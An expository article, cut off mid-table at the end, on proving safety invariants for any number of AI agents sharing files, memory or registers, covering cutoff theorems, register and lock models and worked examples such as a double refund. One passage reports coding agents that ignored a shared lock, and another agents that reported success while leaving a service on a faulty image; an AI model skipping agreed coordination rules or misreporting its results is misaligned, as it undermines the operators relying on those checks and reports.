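# Verifying safety invariants for any number of AI agents that share state

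## The problem: a check with three agents and a system of thousands

Parameterised verification is the branch of computer science that aims to prove that a property holds for a system made of any number of copies of the same program. Researchers developed it for hardware and concurrent programs. Groups of AI agents that share files or memory now raise the same problem, because a developer can thoroughly check a system with three agents, but someone may later run it with three thousand.

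An AI agent here is a program that reads input, uses a language model to choose what to do next, and does it by calling a tool, such as a command that edits a file or a query to a database. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes tool calls as the only way such an agent can observe or change anything outside its context, which is the running text of its instructions, results and output.

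Shared state is anything that one agent can change and another can read. It includes files, database tables, the memory records that agents keep between tasks, and tool registries, the lists agents use to discover tools. The Model Context Protocol standardises how agents discover and call tools, according to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026). Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, also count mailboxes, since any agent can write into another's. They exclude an agent's reasoning, which only that agent can change directly.

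The number of agents varies widely in practice. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the manual for a feature that runs several coding agents side by side, recommends three to five for most work and sets no hard limit. Nicholas Carlini used sixteen in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. Wilson Lin writes in *Towards self-driving codebases* that most runs at Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, peaked at several hundred agents. A Cursor engineer told the blogger Simon Willison that one week-long run peaked at about 2,000 agents at once. These are the companies' own figures, and Fortune (2026) judged such swarms too buggy and too expensive for production. Still, people already run systems with far more agents than they test with.

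### States, steps and invariants

A check needs a model of the system. The usual one starts from a template, the program of which every agent is a copy. Bouyer, Markey and colleagues (2016), in *Reachability in Networks of Register Protocols under Stochastic Schedulers*, specify a template by:

- a finite set Q of local states, the points in its program where an agent can be;
- a starting state in Q;
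- a finite set D of values that one shared record can hold;
- a set of transitions, each of them a single step by a single agent.

Every transition is either a read or a write. A read can move an agent from local state q to local state q′ only if the record holds a particular value d, and it leaves the record unchanged. A write can move an agent from q to q′ whatever value the record holds, and it sets the record to d.

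The size of the system is the number of agents, n. A state of the whole system, written (q1, …, qn; d), lists the local state of every agent and the value in the record. A run begins with all agents in the starting state. Agents then take steps one at a time, and any agent with a possible step may go next. The resulting order is an interleaving of the agents' steps. The model has no clock, so if one agent spends five minutes between two steps, the model represents this as a run in which the others take many steps in the meantime. A check of all interleavings therefore covers every mixture of fast and slow agents.

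A safety invariant is a condition that must hold in every state that some run can reach, for example that two agents never edit the same file at once. If a system violates the invariant, some finite run ends in a bad state, and that run is called a witness. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as every task getting done. No finite run can show that a liveness property is violated, because the good thing might still happen later.

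Model checking is the automatic search for a witness. The checker begins with the initial state, computes every state one step away, and carries on from those until no new state turns up. With finitely many states the search must end, and it ends either with a witness or with a proof that the invariant holds. A test tries some interleavings and model checking covers all of them, but only at the size that someone put into the model. An exhaustive check at one or a few fixed sizes, with no theorem to extend it, is a bounded check. (The established term "bounded model checking" means something else, a limit on the number of steps.)

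### The ticket

Take a shared record that holds either "free" or "taken" and stands for a customer's refund request. Any agent may handle the request. It reads the record, and if the record holds "free" it writes "taken" and pays the customer. The template has four local states:

- From *ready*, an agent that reads "free" moves to *cleared*.
- From *ready*, an agent that reads "taken" moves to *stopped*.
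- From *cleared*, an agent writes "taken" and moves to *acting*, where it pays and remains.

The invariant is that at most one agent is ever in *acting*.

With n = 1 there are 4 × 2 = 8 combinations of local state and record, and a run reaches just three of them: (ready; free), (cleared; free) and (acting; taken). A single agent cannot pay twice, so the invariant holds. With n = 2 it fails:

| Step | What happens | Record | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
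| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Start | free | ready | ready |
| 1 | Agent 1 reads "free" | free | cleared | ready |
| 2 | Agent 2 reads "free" | free | cleared | cleared |
| 3 | Agent 1 writes "taken" | taken | acting | cleared |
| 4 | Agent 2 writes "taken" | taken | acting | acting |

The customer gets two refunds, even though both agents followed their templates. Agent 2 acted on information that became false between its read and its write.

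The two-agent system is small enough to check by hand. A run can reach 11 of its 32 combinations, and of those only (acting, acting; taken) violates the invariant. In two of the six complete runs, one agent reads and writes before the other reads, and the invariant holds. The other four end with both agents paying. The invariant also fails for every larger number of agents, because the additional agents can stay in *ready* while the first two follow the steps in the table above. Merging the read and the write into an atomic operation, a single step that no other agent can interrupt, would remove the witness at every size.

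*S-Bus* (2026), a design for software that sits between agents and their shared records, calls this pattern a "structural race condition". Two agents read the same version of a record and both commit changes based on it, the second without rereading the record after the first commit. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) study a similar problem, in which an agent checks a file or a web service's response, which then changes before the agent uses it. They wrote 66 realistic tasks to look for this problem. Their three countermeasures together reduced the rate of such vulnerabilities in executed runs from 12 to 8 per cent.

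Developers do guard against the simple version of the ticket problem, in which two agents claim the same task. In Anthropic's agent teams, the agents claim tasks from a shared list, and a file lock keeps two of them from claiming the same one. Carlini's agents claimed a task by writing a text file to a shared folder, and git, the version-control system, forced the second agent to pick another task. This protected only the task list. When the sixteen agents reached the Linux kernel, which was in effect one giant task, each of them hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' changes.

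### Why nobody can just check the large system

For the ticket, two agents were enough to find the fault. The obvious plan for a system of three thousand agents is to run the model checker at n = 3,000. The arithmetic rules this out. With |Q| local states per agent and |D| values in the shared record, the number of combinations is |D| × |Q|^n. A modest template with 10 local states and 5 shared values gives 5 × 10^n:

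| Agents | Combinations |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 50 |
| 3 | 5,000 |
| 10 | 50 billion |
| 3,000 | a number with 3,001 digits |

This growth is called the state explosion. Not every combination is reachable, and good tools store large sets of states as compact formulas instead of listing them. *Parameterised Verification for Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros, 2015) reports that tools for multi-agent systems can handle around 10^15 states or more. At 5 × 10^n states for n agents, that is about fourteen agents, and a tool that handles ten times as many states can check only one more.

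Checking every order of steps one by one is even worse. If each of n agents takes exactly two steps, there are (2n)!/2^n possible orders, which is 6 for two agents, 90 for three, and about 2.4 × 10^15 for ten.

Even a faster computer could not check every size, because there is no largest one. A fixed template defines one system for each number of agents n, and this infinite collection of systems is called a parameterised family. Kouvaros considers robot swarms, auctions and online services, whose designers cannot know how many participants will turn up. Even if someone verifies such a system at one size, additional agents might interfere with it in a way that breaks the specification.

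Perhaps, though, a long series of clean checks is good evidence in itself. If the invariant holds for 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 50 agents, what could the fifty-first do? Bouyer and colleagues constructed a template that answers this. Its local states are levels, numbered from 0 to k, and the shared record holds a number, at first 0. The rules are:

- An agent at level i climbs to level i + 1 if it reads i in the record.
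- An agent at level i can write i into the record, but then it drops back to level 0.

Let the invariant be that no agent ever reaches level k. One agent alone can reach level 1 by reading the initial 0. To go higher it must read a 1, but an agent can only write a 1 from level 1, and doing so sends it back to the bottom, so it needs a second agent. With three agents, all three read 0 and climb to level 1. One writes 1 and falls, and the other two read the 1 and climb to level 2. One of those writes 2 and falls, and the last agent reads the 2 and reaches level 3. Bouyer and colleagues prove that, in general, level k can be reached exactly when there are at least k agents.

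If k = 1,000, exhaustive checks of every system size from 1 to 999 agents correctly find no violation, but the system with 1,000 agents can still violate the invariant. They write that a bounded check carries "no information whatsoever about larger systems".

That is strictly true of a bounded check taken alone, but it would be a mistake to read more into it. The example was built to make the point, and its template has 1,001 local states, so anyone who studies it can see that a failure might require many agents. The ticket has four local states and fails at two agents. Kouvaros points to strong empirical evidence that unbounded systems often have a cutoff, a size whose result determines the result for all other sizes. The example still shows that no number of passing checks can, on its own, replace an argument about the template.

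Whether a verdict on a few agents applies to all of them depends on facts about the agents and their shared state. The ticket example suggests that one such fact may be whether an agent can read and write without interruption. It also matters whether any agent differs from the rest, and whether the agents influence each other through something the model leaves out.

### From processors to agents that share tools

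The methods for answering this question are older than language models. A 1992 paper by German and Sistla, which Bouyer and colleagues call seminal, studies networks of identical finite-state processes that communicate in pairs. Standard applications, which Kouvaros also uses in his experiments, include cache-coherence and mutual-exclusion protocols. Cache-coherence protocols keep the processor cores' private copies of the same memory cell in agreement. Mutual-exclusion protocols let at most one program at a time enter a critical section of code, which is the same invariant as the ticket's.

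*Checking Presence Reachability Properties on Parameterized Shared-Memory Systems* (Waldburger, 2023) states the safety problem in the form that carries over most directly to AI agents: given a template and an error state, is it impossible for any agent to reach the error state, however many agents there are? The paper also points out that the computation a parameterised method needs does not depend on the number of agents, so proving the claim for all n can take less computation than checking one large n.

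Agents that share tools also interleave their reads and writes, and their slow decisions make a bad interleaving more likely. Yang and colleagues observe that a language model takes seconds to minutes to decide on its next action, while the tool call finishes in milliseconds. In the ticket example, the agent is deciding between reading "free" and writing "taken". In an ordinary program, the gap between two instructions is tiny, so the bad interleaving is rare. If an agent thinks for a minute, every other agent has time to read the same "free".

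Lyu and colleagues recorded such a failure on a live cluster, a group of machines that runs many services. Agent A had to find and repair every service running on a faulty software image. Agent B had to set up a trial copy of one of those services, using the image that service was running. A listed the services before the trial copy existed, and B read the image before A had repaired it. Both agents reported success, but the trial copy was left on the faulty image, waiting to receive live traffic. If either agent had finished before the other began, the copy would have used the good image. The two agents never wrote to the same object, so a rule against two agents editing the same thing would not have prevented the failure. On ten workloads with this kind of contention, agents without coordination passed 13 per cent of trials.

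Another difference is that a processor core is built to follow its template, while an AI agent can depart from it. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* reports that agents in an early version of Cursor's system claimed tasks through a shared file, with a lock meant to stop two agents from taking the same task. Some agents failed to release the lock, and others updated the file without acquiring it. A proof that covers any number of agents but assumes each one acquires the lock first does not apply to that system, even at n = 2.

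## What a cutoff is and how one is proved

Suppose for now that every agent does follow its template. A cutoff is then a number of agents, c, such that checks on systems no larger than c settle the verdict for all the larger ones. Researchers prove a cutoff for a whole class of templates and a whole class of properties at once, so anyone whose system belongs to the class can use the number without a new proof. Jacobs, Sakr and Zimmermann (2019), in *Promptness and Bounded Fairness in Concurrent and Parameterized Systems*, define it by a condition that must hold for every template in the class, every property in the class and every n ≥ c:

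> The system of size n satisfies the property if and only if the system of size c does.

A model checker then has to run only once, at size c. But this condition doesn't cover smaller sizes, and a system that is safe at c can be unsafe at one of them.

*Reducing Model Checking of the Many to the Few* (Emerson and Kahlon, 2000) uses a condition that also covers the small sizes. The property holds at every size if and only if it holds at every size from 1 to c. Checking this takes c runs of the checker instead of one. If the system has several templates, such as readers and writers, c becomes a list with one number per template, and the checker must run on every combination up to those numbers.

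### Why existence is easy and computing c is hard

For a fixed family and safety invariant, there is always some c for which checking every size up to c is enough. If the invariant holds at every size, any c will do. If it fails at some size, let c be the smallest such size. Jaber, Jacobs and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Verification of Systems with Global Synchronization and Guards*, note that such a cutoff exists but may be too large to be useful. The argument also doesn't show how to find c, because knowing which case applies requires already knowing whether the invariant holds at every size. A useful cutoff theorem therefore gives a formula for c, such as "the number of local states plus one", that anyone can compute from the template.

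The cutoff can be larger than the template's size suggests. Jaber and colleagues describe a template whose local states include a cycle of three and a cycle of five. One agent enters the short cycle and all the others enter the long one. Each later move advances the agents in both cycles by one place. Agents can move to the error state only when both cycles are at their last place at the same time, which first happens after 14 of these moves. Including the entry move and the final move, reaching the error takes 16 moves, and it needs 16 agents because no agent can trigger more than one move. For cycles of p and q places, where p and q have no common factor greater than 1, it needs p × q + 1 agents. Templates that communicate by broadcast can have far larger cutoffs, which no tower of exponentials of fixed height in the size of the template can bound.

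A result in *Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems* (Apt and Kozen, 1986) rules out a general method for computing c. The proof builds a family in which the system of size n carries out the first n steps of a Turing machine. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, has a finite table of rules and a head that, at each step, reads and rewrites one cell of a tape and then moves to a neighbouring cell. No algorithm can decide, for every Turing machine, whether it ever halts.

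We can picture such a family as a row of agents, each holding one cell of the tape. An agent's local state records the symbol in its cell and, if the head is there, the machine's current internal state. At each step, the agent with the head rewrites its symbol and passes the head to a neighbour. The template is the same for every n. With n agents there are enough cells for n steps, because a head that starts at the first cell cannot use more than n cells in that time.

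Now let the invariant be "the machine has not halted". If the machine halts after a million steps, the invariant fails for every system with at least a million agents, and possibly for smaller ones. If it never halts, the invariant holds at every size. An algorithm that could settle every such family would decide which machines halt. Each family has a cutoff, by the argument above, but no program can compute it for all of them. If one could, a model checker could check every size up to the cutoff c and determine whether the machine halts. Spalazzi and Spegni (2014), in *Parameterized Model-Checking of Timed Systems with Conjunctive Guards*, mention a similar later result, that some parameterised systems have a cutoff that is not computable.

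A particular family may still be easy to verify despite this impossibility. According to Jaber and colleagues, researchers have responded to the impossibility in two ways. Some build methods that accept a broad range of systems but may never finish. Others restrict the systems so that a method is sure to finish, and cutoff theorems come from this second approach. A developer who wants to use a cutoff theorem has to check that the system meets its restrictions.

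### Moving a witness up and down

To prove that c agents is a cutoff for a safety invariant, we take a witness, which is a run that violates the invariant, and construct a corresponding one for a different number of agents. The proof must show that any violation possible with c agents is still possible with c + 1, and that any violation possible with a larger number, such as 3,000, is already possible with c.

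The upward half is usually the easy one, because the additional agent can do nothing, as in the ticket example. A witness against a safety invariant is finite, so it may end before the idle agent's turn comes. The argument does require that the idle agent's presence not block any other agent. A family with this property is monotone, meaning that adding agents never removes a possible run of the agents already there. In a monotone family, a violation at one size also occurs at every larger size. So if there is no violation at size c, there is none at any smaller size, and checking c alone is enough.

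Liveness properties usually come with a fairness assumption that every agent keeps moving, which an idle new agent would violate. Jacobs and colleagues therefore have the new agent copy the moves of an existing one. Only one agent can move at a time in an interleaving, so the two agents make each copied move in consecutive steps.

The downward half of the proof determines the number c. It must specify which agents to keep and then show that they can still take all their steps, even though the discarded agents may have written a value or occupied a state that the kept agents needed.

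Emerson and Kahlon's guarded processes show how both halves work. In their model there is no shared record. Each transition carries a guard, a condition on the local states of the other agents, and an agent tests the guard and moves in one atomic operation. A team of agents with a status board that always displays everyone's current state correctly would fit the model, as long as an agent could read the board and act on it without interruption. Emerson and Kahlon treat two kinds of guard:

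- A disjunctive guard is true if at least one other agent is in one of the listed states, for example "some other agent is reviewing".
- A conjunctive guard is true if all other agents are in one of the listed states, for example "no other agent is editing". The list must include the initial state.

Their theorem covers templates whose guards are all disjunctive or all conjunctive, but not templates that mix the two. With either kind of guard, adding an idle agent cannot make a true guard false. A disjunctive guard requires at least one other agent to meet a condition, so an extra agent cannot falsify it. A conjunctive guard requires all other agents to meet a condition, and the idle agent meets it because it stays in its initial state, which every conjunctive guard permits.

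For disjunctive guards, the downward half of the proof starts with a witness in which agent 1 reaches an error state. The system can be any size, and its template has |S| local states.

1. Keep agent 1 and all its moves.
2. List every local state that any other agent visits in the witness. For each of them, find the agent that gets there first. Assign one agent in the small system to copy its moves up to that arrival and then stay there for good.
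3. Discard all the other agents.

Whenever an agent occupies a local state in the large system, a copy occupies that state in the small one, because the copy arrived no later and never leaves. A disjunctive guard needs only one such agent, so every guard that was true in the large system is true in the small one. The small system needs at most one copy for each of the |S| states, plus agent 1, for a total of |S| + 1 agents. Jacobs and colleagues call this "flooding" the states. With ten local states, a witness involving 3,000 agents shrinks to one with 11, and the 10^11 combinations at that size are within the range that Kouvaros reports for current tools.

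In general, Emerson and Kahlon obtain a cutoff of |S| + 1 for properties of a single agent and |S| + 2 for properties of a pair. For disjunctive guards and an error state that no agent may reach, they don't need to check a large system. They start a list with the initial state and add a local state whenever a transition leads to it from a listed state and the guard names at least one listed state, until there are no more states to add. With enough agents, flooding can fill every state on the list at once, so the list contains exactly the states that some agent can reach in a system of some size. The invariant holds for every n if the error state is not on the list.

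Flooding needs more agents under a fairness assumption, because the copies cannot stay in one state forever. Jacobs and colleagues let two agents take turns, so that one stays in the state while the other moves, which raises their cutoff for disjunctive guards to 2|S| + 1. For conjunctive guards, Spalazzi and Spegni extended Emerson and Kahlon's theorem to agents with clocks, whose steps depend on elapsed time, and the cutoff stayed the same.

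Conjunctive guards allow a much shorter proof of safety. Removing agents can never falsify a condition on "all other agents", so the proof can keep only the agents involved in the violation. Emerson and Kahlon apply this to mutual exclusion. Each agent is outside the critical section, trying to enter it, or inside it, and a trying agent may enter if no other agent is inside. If two agents could be inside together in a large system, they could get there by the same moves without the other agents. The invariant therefore holds for every size if it holds for two agents, which it does. The liveness property that every trying agent eventually enters has a cutoff of 4, which is |S| + 1 for three local states, and this property fails.

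Mutual exclusion holds here because an agent tests the guard and enters in a single step, unlike the agents in the ticket example.

### Token rings

Idle agents would ruin a token ring. Here the agents form a circle and communicate only by passing a single token to the next agent, for instance a permission to edit a shared file. An agent that kept the token for ever would stop everyone else. Emerson and Namjoshi, whose theorem Jacobs and Bloem (2014) restate in *Parameterized Synthesis*, therefore assume that agents pass the token on fairly. They also exclude properties that refer to "the next step", because these could be used to count how many agents are in the circle. The ring sizes to check then depend only on which agents the property mentions:

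| The property concerns | Sizes to check |
| --- | --- |
| any one agent | up to 2 |
| an agent and the next one in the ring | up to 3 |
| any two agents | up to 4 |
| an agent, the next one, and any third agent | up to 5 |

The invariant that no two agents ever edit at the same time is about pairs of agents, so checking it in rings of up to four agents is enough to determine whether it holds in rings of 3,000.

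The numbers can be explained by what the agents in the property can observe. They can observe only that the token enters a stretch of other agents and some time later leaves it, which is true whether the stretch has one agent or a thousand. One agent can therefore stand in for each stretch. Two agents in the property divide the ring into two stretches, so four agents are enough. If the property requires the two to be neighbours, only one stretch remains, and three are enough.

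All this depends on the token being blank, which, as Emerson and Kahlon point out, means that agents cannot use it to pass values. Jaber and colleagues report that the problem becomes undecidable if the token can carry a single bit, even when agents have finitely many local states. Requiring a blank token is a demanding restriction for AI agents, since an agent that hands over permission to edit a file will usually hand over the edited file as well.

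### Eight slots and a safety notice

Consider a shared memory with eight slots. At the start, one slot holds a safety notice, such as an instruction never to delete customer data, and the other seven are empty. Each agent appends one entry. When the memory is full, a new entry replaces the oldest. The invariant is that the notice is in the memory.

Seven agents fill the seven empty slots, and the notice survives. With an eighth agent, the memory is already full when the last entry arrives, so the notice is dropped because it is the oldest item. The invariant holds for n = 1 to 7 and fails for all n ≥ 8, so exhaustive checks with three or four agents correctly find no violations.

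An agent in this template has two local states, *before* and *after* its entry. For this invariant the memory needs nine values: the number of entries added while the notice survives, from 0 to 7, or "notice gone". The formula |S| + 1 from guarded processes, which would give three agents here, does not apply because it relies on flooding, and flooding does not work when the shared state can count. One agent that has written its entry can stand in for a hundred others if a guard only tests whether some agent is in *after*, but it cannot fill seven slots.

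The cutoff is still easy to prove. The family is monotone because an agent that has not yet written anything leaves the memory unchanged. In the other direction, a witness contains at least eight appends by eight different agents, and the proof can keep the first eight and discard the rest. So c = 8, and for a memory of m slots c = m. This result depends on the rule of one entry per agent. If an agent may append as often as it likes, a single agent can push the notice out, and the violation already appears at n = 1. How c depends on the kind of access agents have to shared state is a large subject, but even this small case shows that the formula for c has to account for the shared state.

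### An agent that finds itself alone

In the second case, an agent may skip the review of its changes if the registry lists no other agent. The invariant is that no unreviewed change goes live. Suppose the registry lists all n agents from the start. With n = 1, the agent finds no other agent listed, so it can skip the review and violate the invariant. With two or more agents, each always finds another listed, so every change is reviewed.

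Adding a second agent removes a run that was possible with one, so the family is not monotone. The number 2 satisfies Jacobs and colleagues' condition, since all sizes from 2 up have the same verdict. A developer who relied on that condition and checked only two agents would miss the only unsafe size, which is 1. Under Emerson and Kahlon's condition, c is also 2, but the developer must check both sizes 1 and 2, and would find the violation at 1. This matters in practice because a system tested with three agents may well run with one when there is little work.

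"No other agent is listed" is a conjunctive guard. Here agents are listed from the start, so the guard excludes the initial state, which Emerson and Kahlon's theorem does not allow. If agents instead add themselves to the registry as their first step, the initial state is "unlisted", the guard permits it, and idle agents no longer affect the guard. The family is then monotone, and it is unsafe at every size. With 3,000 agents, one can register and publish an unreviewed change before any of the other 2,999 has registered. The same happens if agents leave the registry when they finish, because the last one remaining is the only one listed. Whether the large system is safe therefore depends on when agents join and leave the registry, which developers may not think of as a safety feature.

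Jaber and colleagues point out that if a transition's guard requires all agents to be outside some local state, adding one agent in that state disables the transition. They recover a form of monotonicity by restricting the template. Roughly, when the agents that trigger a step arrive in states that some guard permits, all other agents must also arrive in permitted states or be able to reach them by themselves. Additional agents can then follow the rest without blocking any transitions.

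### Why checks on three agents work as often as they do

Many developers check three or four agents without a theorem showing that this is enough. The usual justification is the small-scope hypothesis, a rule of thumb that most bugs show up in small instances. One could test it by collecting bugs and counting how many do. Unlike this hypothesis, a cutoff is a theorem about every template in a class, and one counterexample would refute it.

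The evidence for the hypothesis is quite good. Jaber and colleagues found cutoffs for seven applications, among them a lock service, a key-value store and a landing protocol NASA proposed for airports without control towers. The templates had between 5 and 26 local states, and every cutoff was between 2 and 5. Checks at the cutoff took from 0.12 to 17.1 seconds. All checks with more than nine processes exceeded the 30-minute limit.

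The cutoffs in these seven applications are small because each equals the number of agents involved in the forbidden situation. For example, in a network of smoke detectors where at most two should report a fire, a violation takes three reporting detectors, and the cutoff is 3. People tend to write invariants about two or three agents, such as "no two agents edit the same file", and in many designs a violation can occur without the other agents.

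These applications are not a random sample, because Jaber and colleagues chose systems that satisfy the conditions of their cutoff theorems. That choice would tend to exclude systems with large cutoffs. Their own template that needs 16 agents, and the one from Bouyer and colleagues that needs as many agents as it has levels, show what can happen outside those conditions. Both were built to make a point, but the memory with eight slots seems more ordinary, since any store that drops old entries when full behaves this way.

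Even in this case, a defender of the hypothesis can fairly reply that a small instance should be small in every respect, and a model with four agents and eight slots is small only in its number of agents. With the memory cut to two slots, two agents are enough to lose the notice, and a bounded check finds the fault immediately. When looking for bugs, it is therefore sound practice to shrink capacities, retry limits and queue lengths along with the number of agents, and to include n = 1. A clean result still doesn't show that the full system is safe. That would require a proof that a two-slot memory faithfully represents an eight-slot one.

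In statistical extrapolation, a tester runs the real system many times at several sizes, records how often it fails, and extends the trend to sizes that nobody has run. If 3,000 independent runs with seven agents all keep the notice, the failure rate at that size is below about 0.1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. With eight agents, every run in which all of them write their entry loses the notice. The observed failure rates for one to seven agents are all zero, and no reasonable curve through them jumps to 100 per cent at eight. Extrapolation assumes that behaviour changes smoothly with n, but here it changes suddenly when the memory fills up.

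The runs also sample only the interleavings that occurred, so a test with fast agents may miss a double refund that a slower model in production will cause. A low measured failure rate therefore gives little assurance about an invariant that must never fail. But measurement does capture the behavior of agents that depart from their template, which a cutoff theorem does not cover.

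## How agents access shared state decides how many must be checked

In the memory with eight slots, the formula for guarded processes gave the wrong cutoff because the shared state could store a count. More generally, a cutoff depends on what an agent can do to the shared state in one step that no other agent can interrupt. With the weakest kind of access, that step is one read or one write. Stronger kinds let an agent claim a record, change a counter, or move every other agent in one such step. Stronger access makes more designs safe, but it usually makes their safety harder to prove.

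### Separate reads and writes

The ticket's record is a register. It holds one value from a finite set, and agents read and write it in separate steps. Suppose that in some run agent 1 reaches a local state q. Add one more agent, a copycat, and let it repeat every step of agent 1 immediately afterwards:

- When agent 1 reads a value, the copycat can read it too, because a read leaves the record unchanged.
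- When agent 1 writes a value, the copycat writes the same value over it. A write is always possible, and this one changes nothing.

The other agents find the same values as before, so they can still take all their steps. At the end, agent 1 and the copycat are both in q. Waldburger states this for any number of registers. Adding more copycats can put any number of agents in q.

Identical agents therefore cannot guarantee "at most one agent acts" by reading and writing alone, unless no agent can ever act. The double refund is the simplest case, since agent 2 just repeats agent 1's steps. Reading the record a second time before writing would not help, because the copycat would also read it again and find what agent 1 found.

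The same argument reduces the computation needed for verification. Any occupied local state could hold more agents, so a checker only has to record which local states are occupied, not how many agents are in each. With 10 local states and 5 register values, there are fewer than 2^10 × 5 = 5,120 combinations of occupied states and register values, regardless of the number of agents. Waldburger proves that searching these combinations gives the right answer for every invariant about which states are occupied and what the registers hold.

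The search time depends on the registers. According to Bouyer and colleagues, polynomial time is enough for identical agents that share one register. Waldburger allows several registers, each starting with a value that no agent can write again. Deciding whether some agent can reach an error state is then NP-complete, so a violation is quick to confirm once found, but all known methods may need exponential time to find one. The problem is hard because the first write to a register permanently destroys its initial value. Every agent that needs to read that value must do so earlier, so the checker has to find an order of writes that works for all the registers.

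### A leader with identical helpers

Many teams have a leader, one agent with its own template, such as an orchestrator that hands out work. The copycat argument does not apply to the leader, because the system has only one leader. A team that reads and writes one register can therefore prevent duplicate refunds by letting only the leader pay them.

Esparza, Ganty and Majumdar (2013), in *Parameterized Verification of Asynchronous Shared-Memory Systems*, study a leader and any number of identical contributors that share one register. They prove that the leader cannot distinguish the contributors, however many there are, from a small set of simulators, one for each value of the register. The proof simplifies a run in three stages:

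1. Suppose a contributor writes a value and then carries on. Add a copycat that follows it up to that write, and let the copycat write second. Anyone who reads the register now reads the copycat's value, which is the same, so the first contributor's write no longer matters.
2. Repeat this until every contributor makes at most one write that matters, and makes it as its last step.
3. For each value, find the contributor that writes it first. Copies of this contributor can wait just before that write and take the place of everyone who writes the value later.

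Once a value has appeared, it is available whenever the leader needs it. A simulator may repeat its write, and each repetition stands for one more real agent, so checking as many agents as there are values may not be enough. But if all templates have finitely many states, a shortest violation in the simplified system has polynomially many steps, so the cutoff is polynomial in the size of the two templates.

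The complexity of the safety problem depends on what kind of machine the agents are:

| Leader and contributors | Safety problem |
| --- | --- |
| All finite-state | coNP-complete |
| One side finite-state, the other with a stack | coNP-complete |
| All with a stack | PSPACE-complete |
| Any programs, each limited to k steps | coNP-complete |

A stack lets a machine make nested calls, as a recursive program does. Deciding whether a system is safe is coNP-complete when deciding whether it is unsafe is NP-complete. PSPACE-complete problems can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, and researchers believe they are harder than coNP-complete ones. The last row is the closest to an AI agent with a fixed budget of steps. It limits each agent's steps, but the whole run can be any length because the number of contributors is unlimited.

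Even the finite-state case is hard, because the leader can use contributors as memory. To store a variable, the leader writes the variable's name in the register, contributors propose 0 or 1, and the leader announces one of the proposals. Contributors that read the announcement return that value from then on. The leader can then raise the error if the stored values satisfy a logical formula, so proving the system safe means proving that no values satisfy the formula.

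### Fresh registers in every round

Some teams of agents open a new file for each iteration of their work. *Parameterized safety verification of round-based shared-memory systems* (Markey and Sankur, 2022) models this with rounds. Each agent has its own round number, and each round has a fresh set of registers. An agent can write only to the registers of its current round, and can read only from that round and a fixed number of earlier ones.

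The motivating example is a consensus algorithm by Aspnes, in which any number of agents agree on 0 or 1. Each round has two registers, one for each answer. An agent reads both and, if exactly one is marked, adopts that answer. It then marks the register for its answer. If the other answer's register in the previous round is still blank, the agent returns its own answer; otherwise it goes on to the next round. No two agents return different answers, however many there are.

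This is compatible with the copycat argument, because a copycat returns the same answer as the agent it follows. Identical agents that only read and write can therefore agree on whether to pay a refund, but they can't agree on which of them pays it.

Rounds can make the cutoff much larger. If an agent can reach an error state in round k, then 2|Q|(k + 1) + 1 agents are enough for this to happen, where |Q| is the number of local states. A system that never leaves round 0 is an ordinary register system, so its cutoff is at most 2|Q| + 1, or 21 agents for ten local states. But k can be exponential in the size of the template. Markey and Sankur build a template, with size proportional to m, in which agents store the bits of an m-bit binary counter that goes up by one in every round. Each increase uses up another agent, and an agent reaches the error state when the top bit becomes 1, in round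 2^(m−1). With a 13-bit counter, it takes roughly 4,096 agents to reach the error state.

The safety problem is PSPACE-complete, so a general method exists even though the numbers of agents and registers are unlimited. The paper's algorithm tracks the order in which agents first write to the registers and needs only polynomial memory, whereas checking the 13-bit counter at the cutoff would be infeasible.

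### Atomic claims and locks

Now suppose an agent that finds "free" writes "taken" in the same atomic operation. The copycat can't repeat agent 1's step, because that step changes the record to "taken". The record changes from "free" to "taken" only once, and only the agent that makes this change can enter *acting*, so the ticket is safe for any number of agents.

A lock is a record that agents claim in this way and later release. While an agent holds the lock, it can take many steps without interference from others that also respect it. The following example shows how much this can change the cutoff. Twelve on–off flags, all off at first, hold a number in binary. Each agent adds one to the number and stops. To do so it goes through the flags in order:

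- If a flag is off, the agent turns it on and stops.
- If a flag is on, the agent turns it off and goes on to the next one.

The invariant is that no agent ever passes the twelfth flag, which would mean the counter had overflowed. Suppose first that each agent holds a lock from start to finish. The additions are then correct, and the 4,096th agent causes the overflow, so the invariant holds for up to 4,095 agents and fails for any larger number. The agent template in this example has about forty local states.

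Without the lock, 13 agents are enough. Agent 1 turns on the first flag, and the other twelve read it as on before any of them turns it off. They then turn it off, one after another. Agent 2 reads the second flag as off, turns it on and stops, and the remaining eleven read it as on. This repeats at each flag until the thirteenth agent passes the last one. The lock prevents this race, which a check with 13 agents could detect. The remaining limit comes from the counter's capacity, and no check with fewer than 4,096 agents would detect it.

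Atomic access also makes the general problem harder. Esparza and colleagues explain that an agent can read a message and erase it in one step, so that it knows no other agent received it. A leader can use this to give each contributor its own name. The named agents can then serve as memory cells, which makes the safety problem PSPACE-hard for finite-state agents and undecidable for agents with stacks. The register problems have lower complexity because their agents lack atomic access, which is also why the ticket is unsafe.

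German and Sistla studied agents that communicate in pairs, where two agents take a step together. Checking safety with one atomic record is no harder than checking it in their model with a leader, because an atomic claim is a joint step between an agent and a record, with the record acting as the leader. Waldburger reports that checking safety in that model with a leader is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning that it can take memory exponential in the size of the template.

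Bouyer and colleagues show that atomic access can remove a cutoff, though for a different kind of property. They ask whether some agent reaches a target with probability 1 when a scheduler picks every step at random. With separate reads and writes, the answer always stays the same beyond some number of agents. But they give a template with atomic operations for which the answer is yes exactly when the number of agents is odd. Safety invariants do not behave like this under atomic claims, because the family is monotone, since an idle agent that has claimed nothing blocks no other agent.

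### Shared counters

Agents often share numbers, such as a remaining budget or the number of free slots. *Safety Analysis of Parameterized Networks with Shared Counters* (Roupin, 2026) studies identical agents that share counters, which start at 0 and have no upper limit. In one atomic step, an agent can add one to a counter, subtract one if the counter is above zero, or test whether it is zero.

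Roupin asks whether some agent can reach a given local state, and whether all agents can be in it at once. Checking an ordinary safety invariant requires only the first question. The second matters for invariants such as "the agents are never all waiting". Idle agents can't be ignored in that case, because the invariant is violated only if they reach the waiting state too.

| Counters | Can some agent reach the state? | Can all agents be in it at once? |
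| --- | --- | --- |
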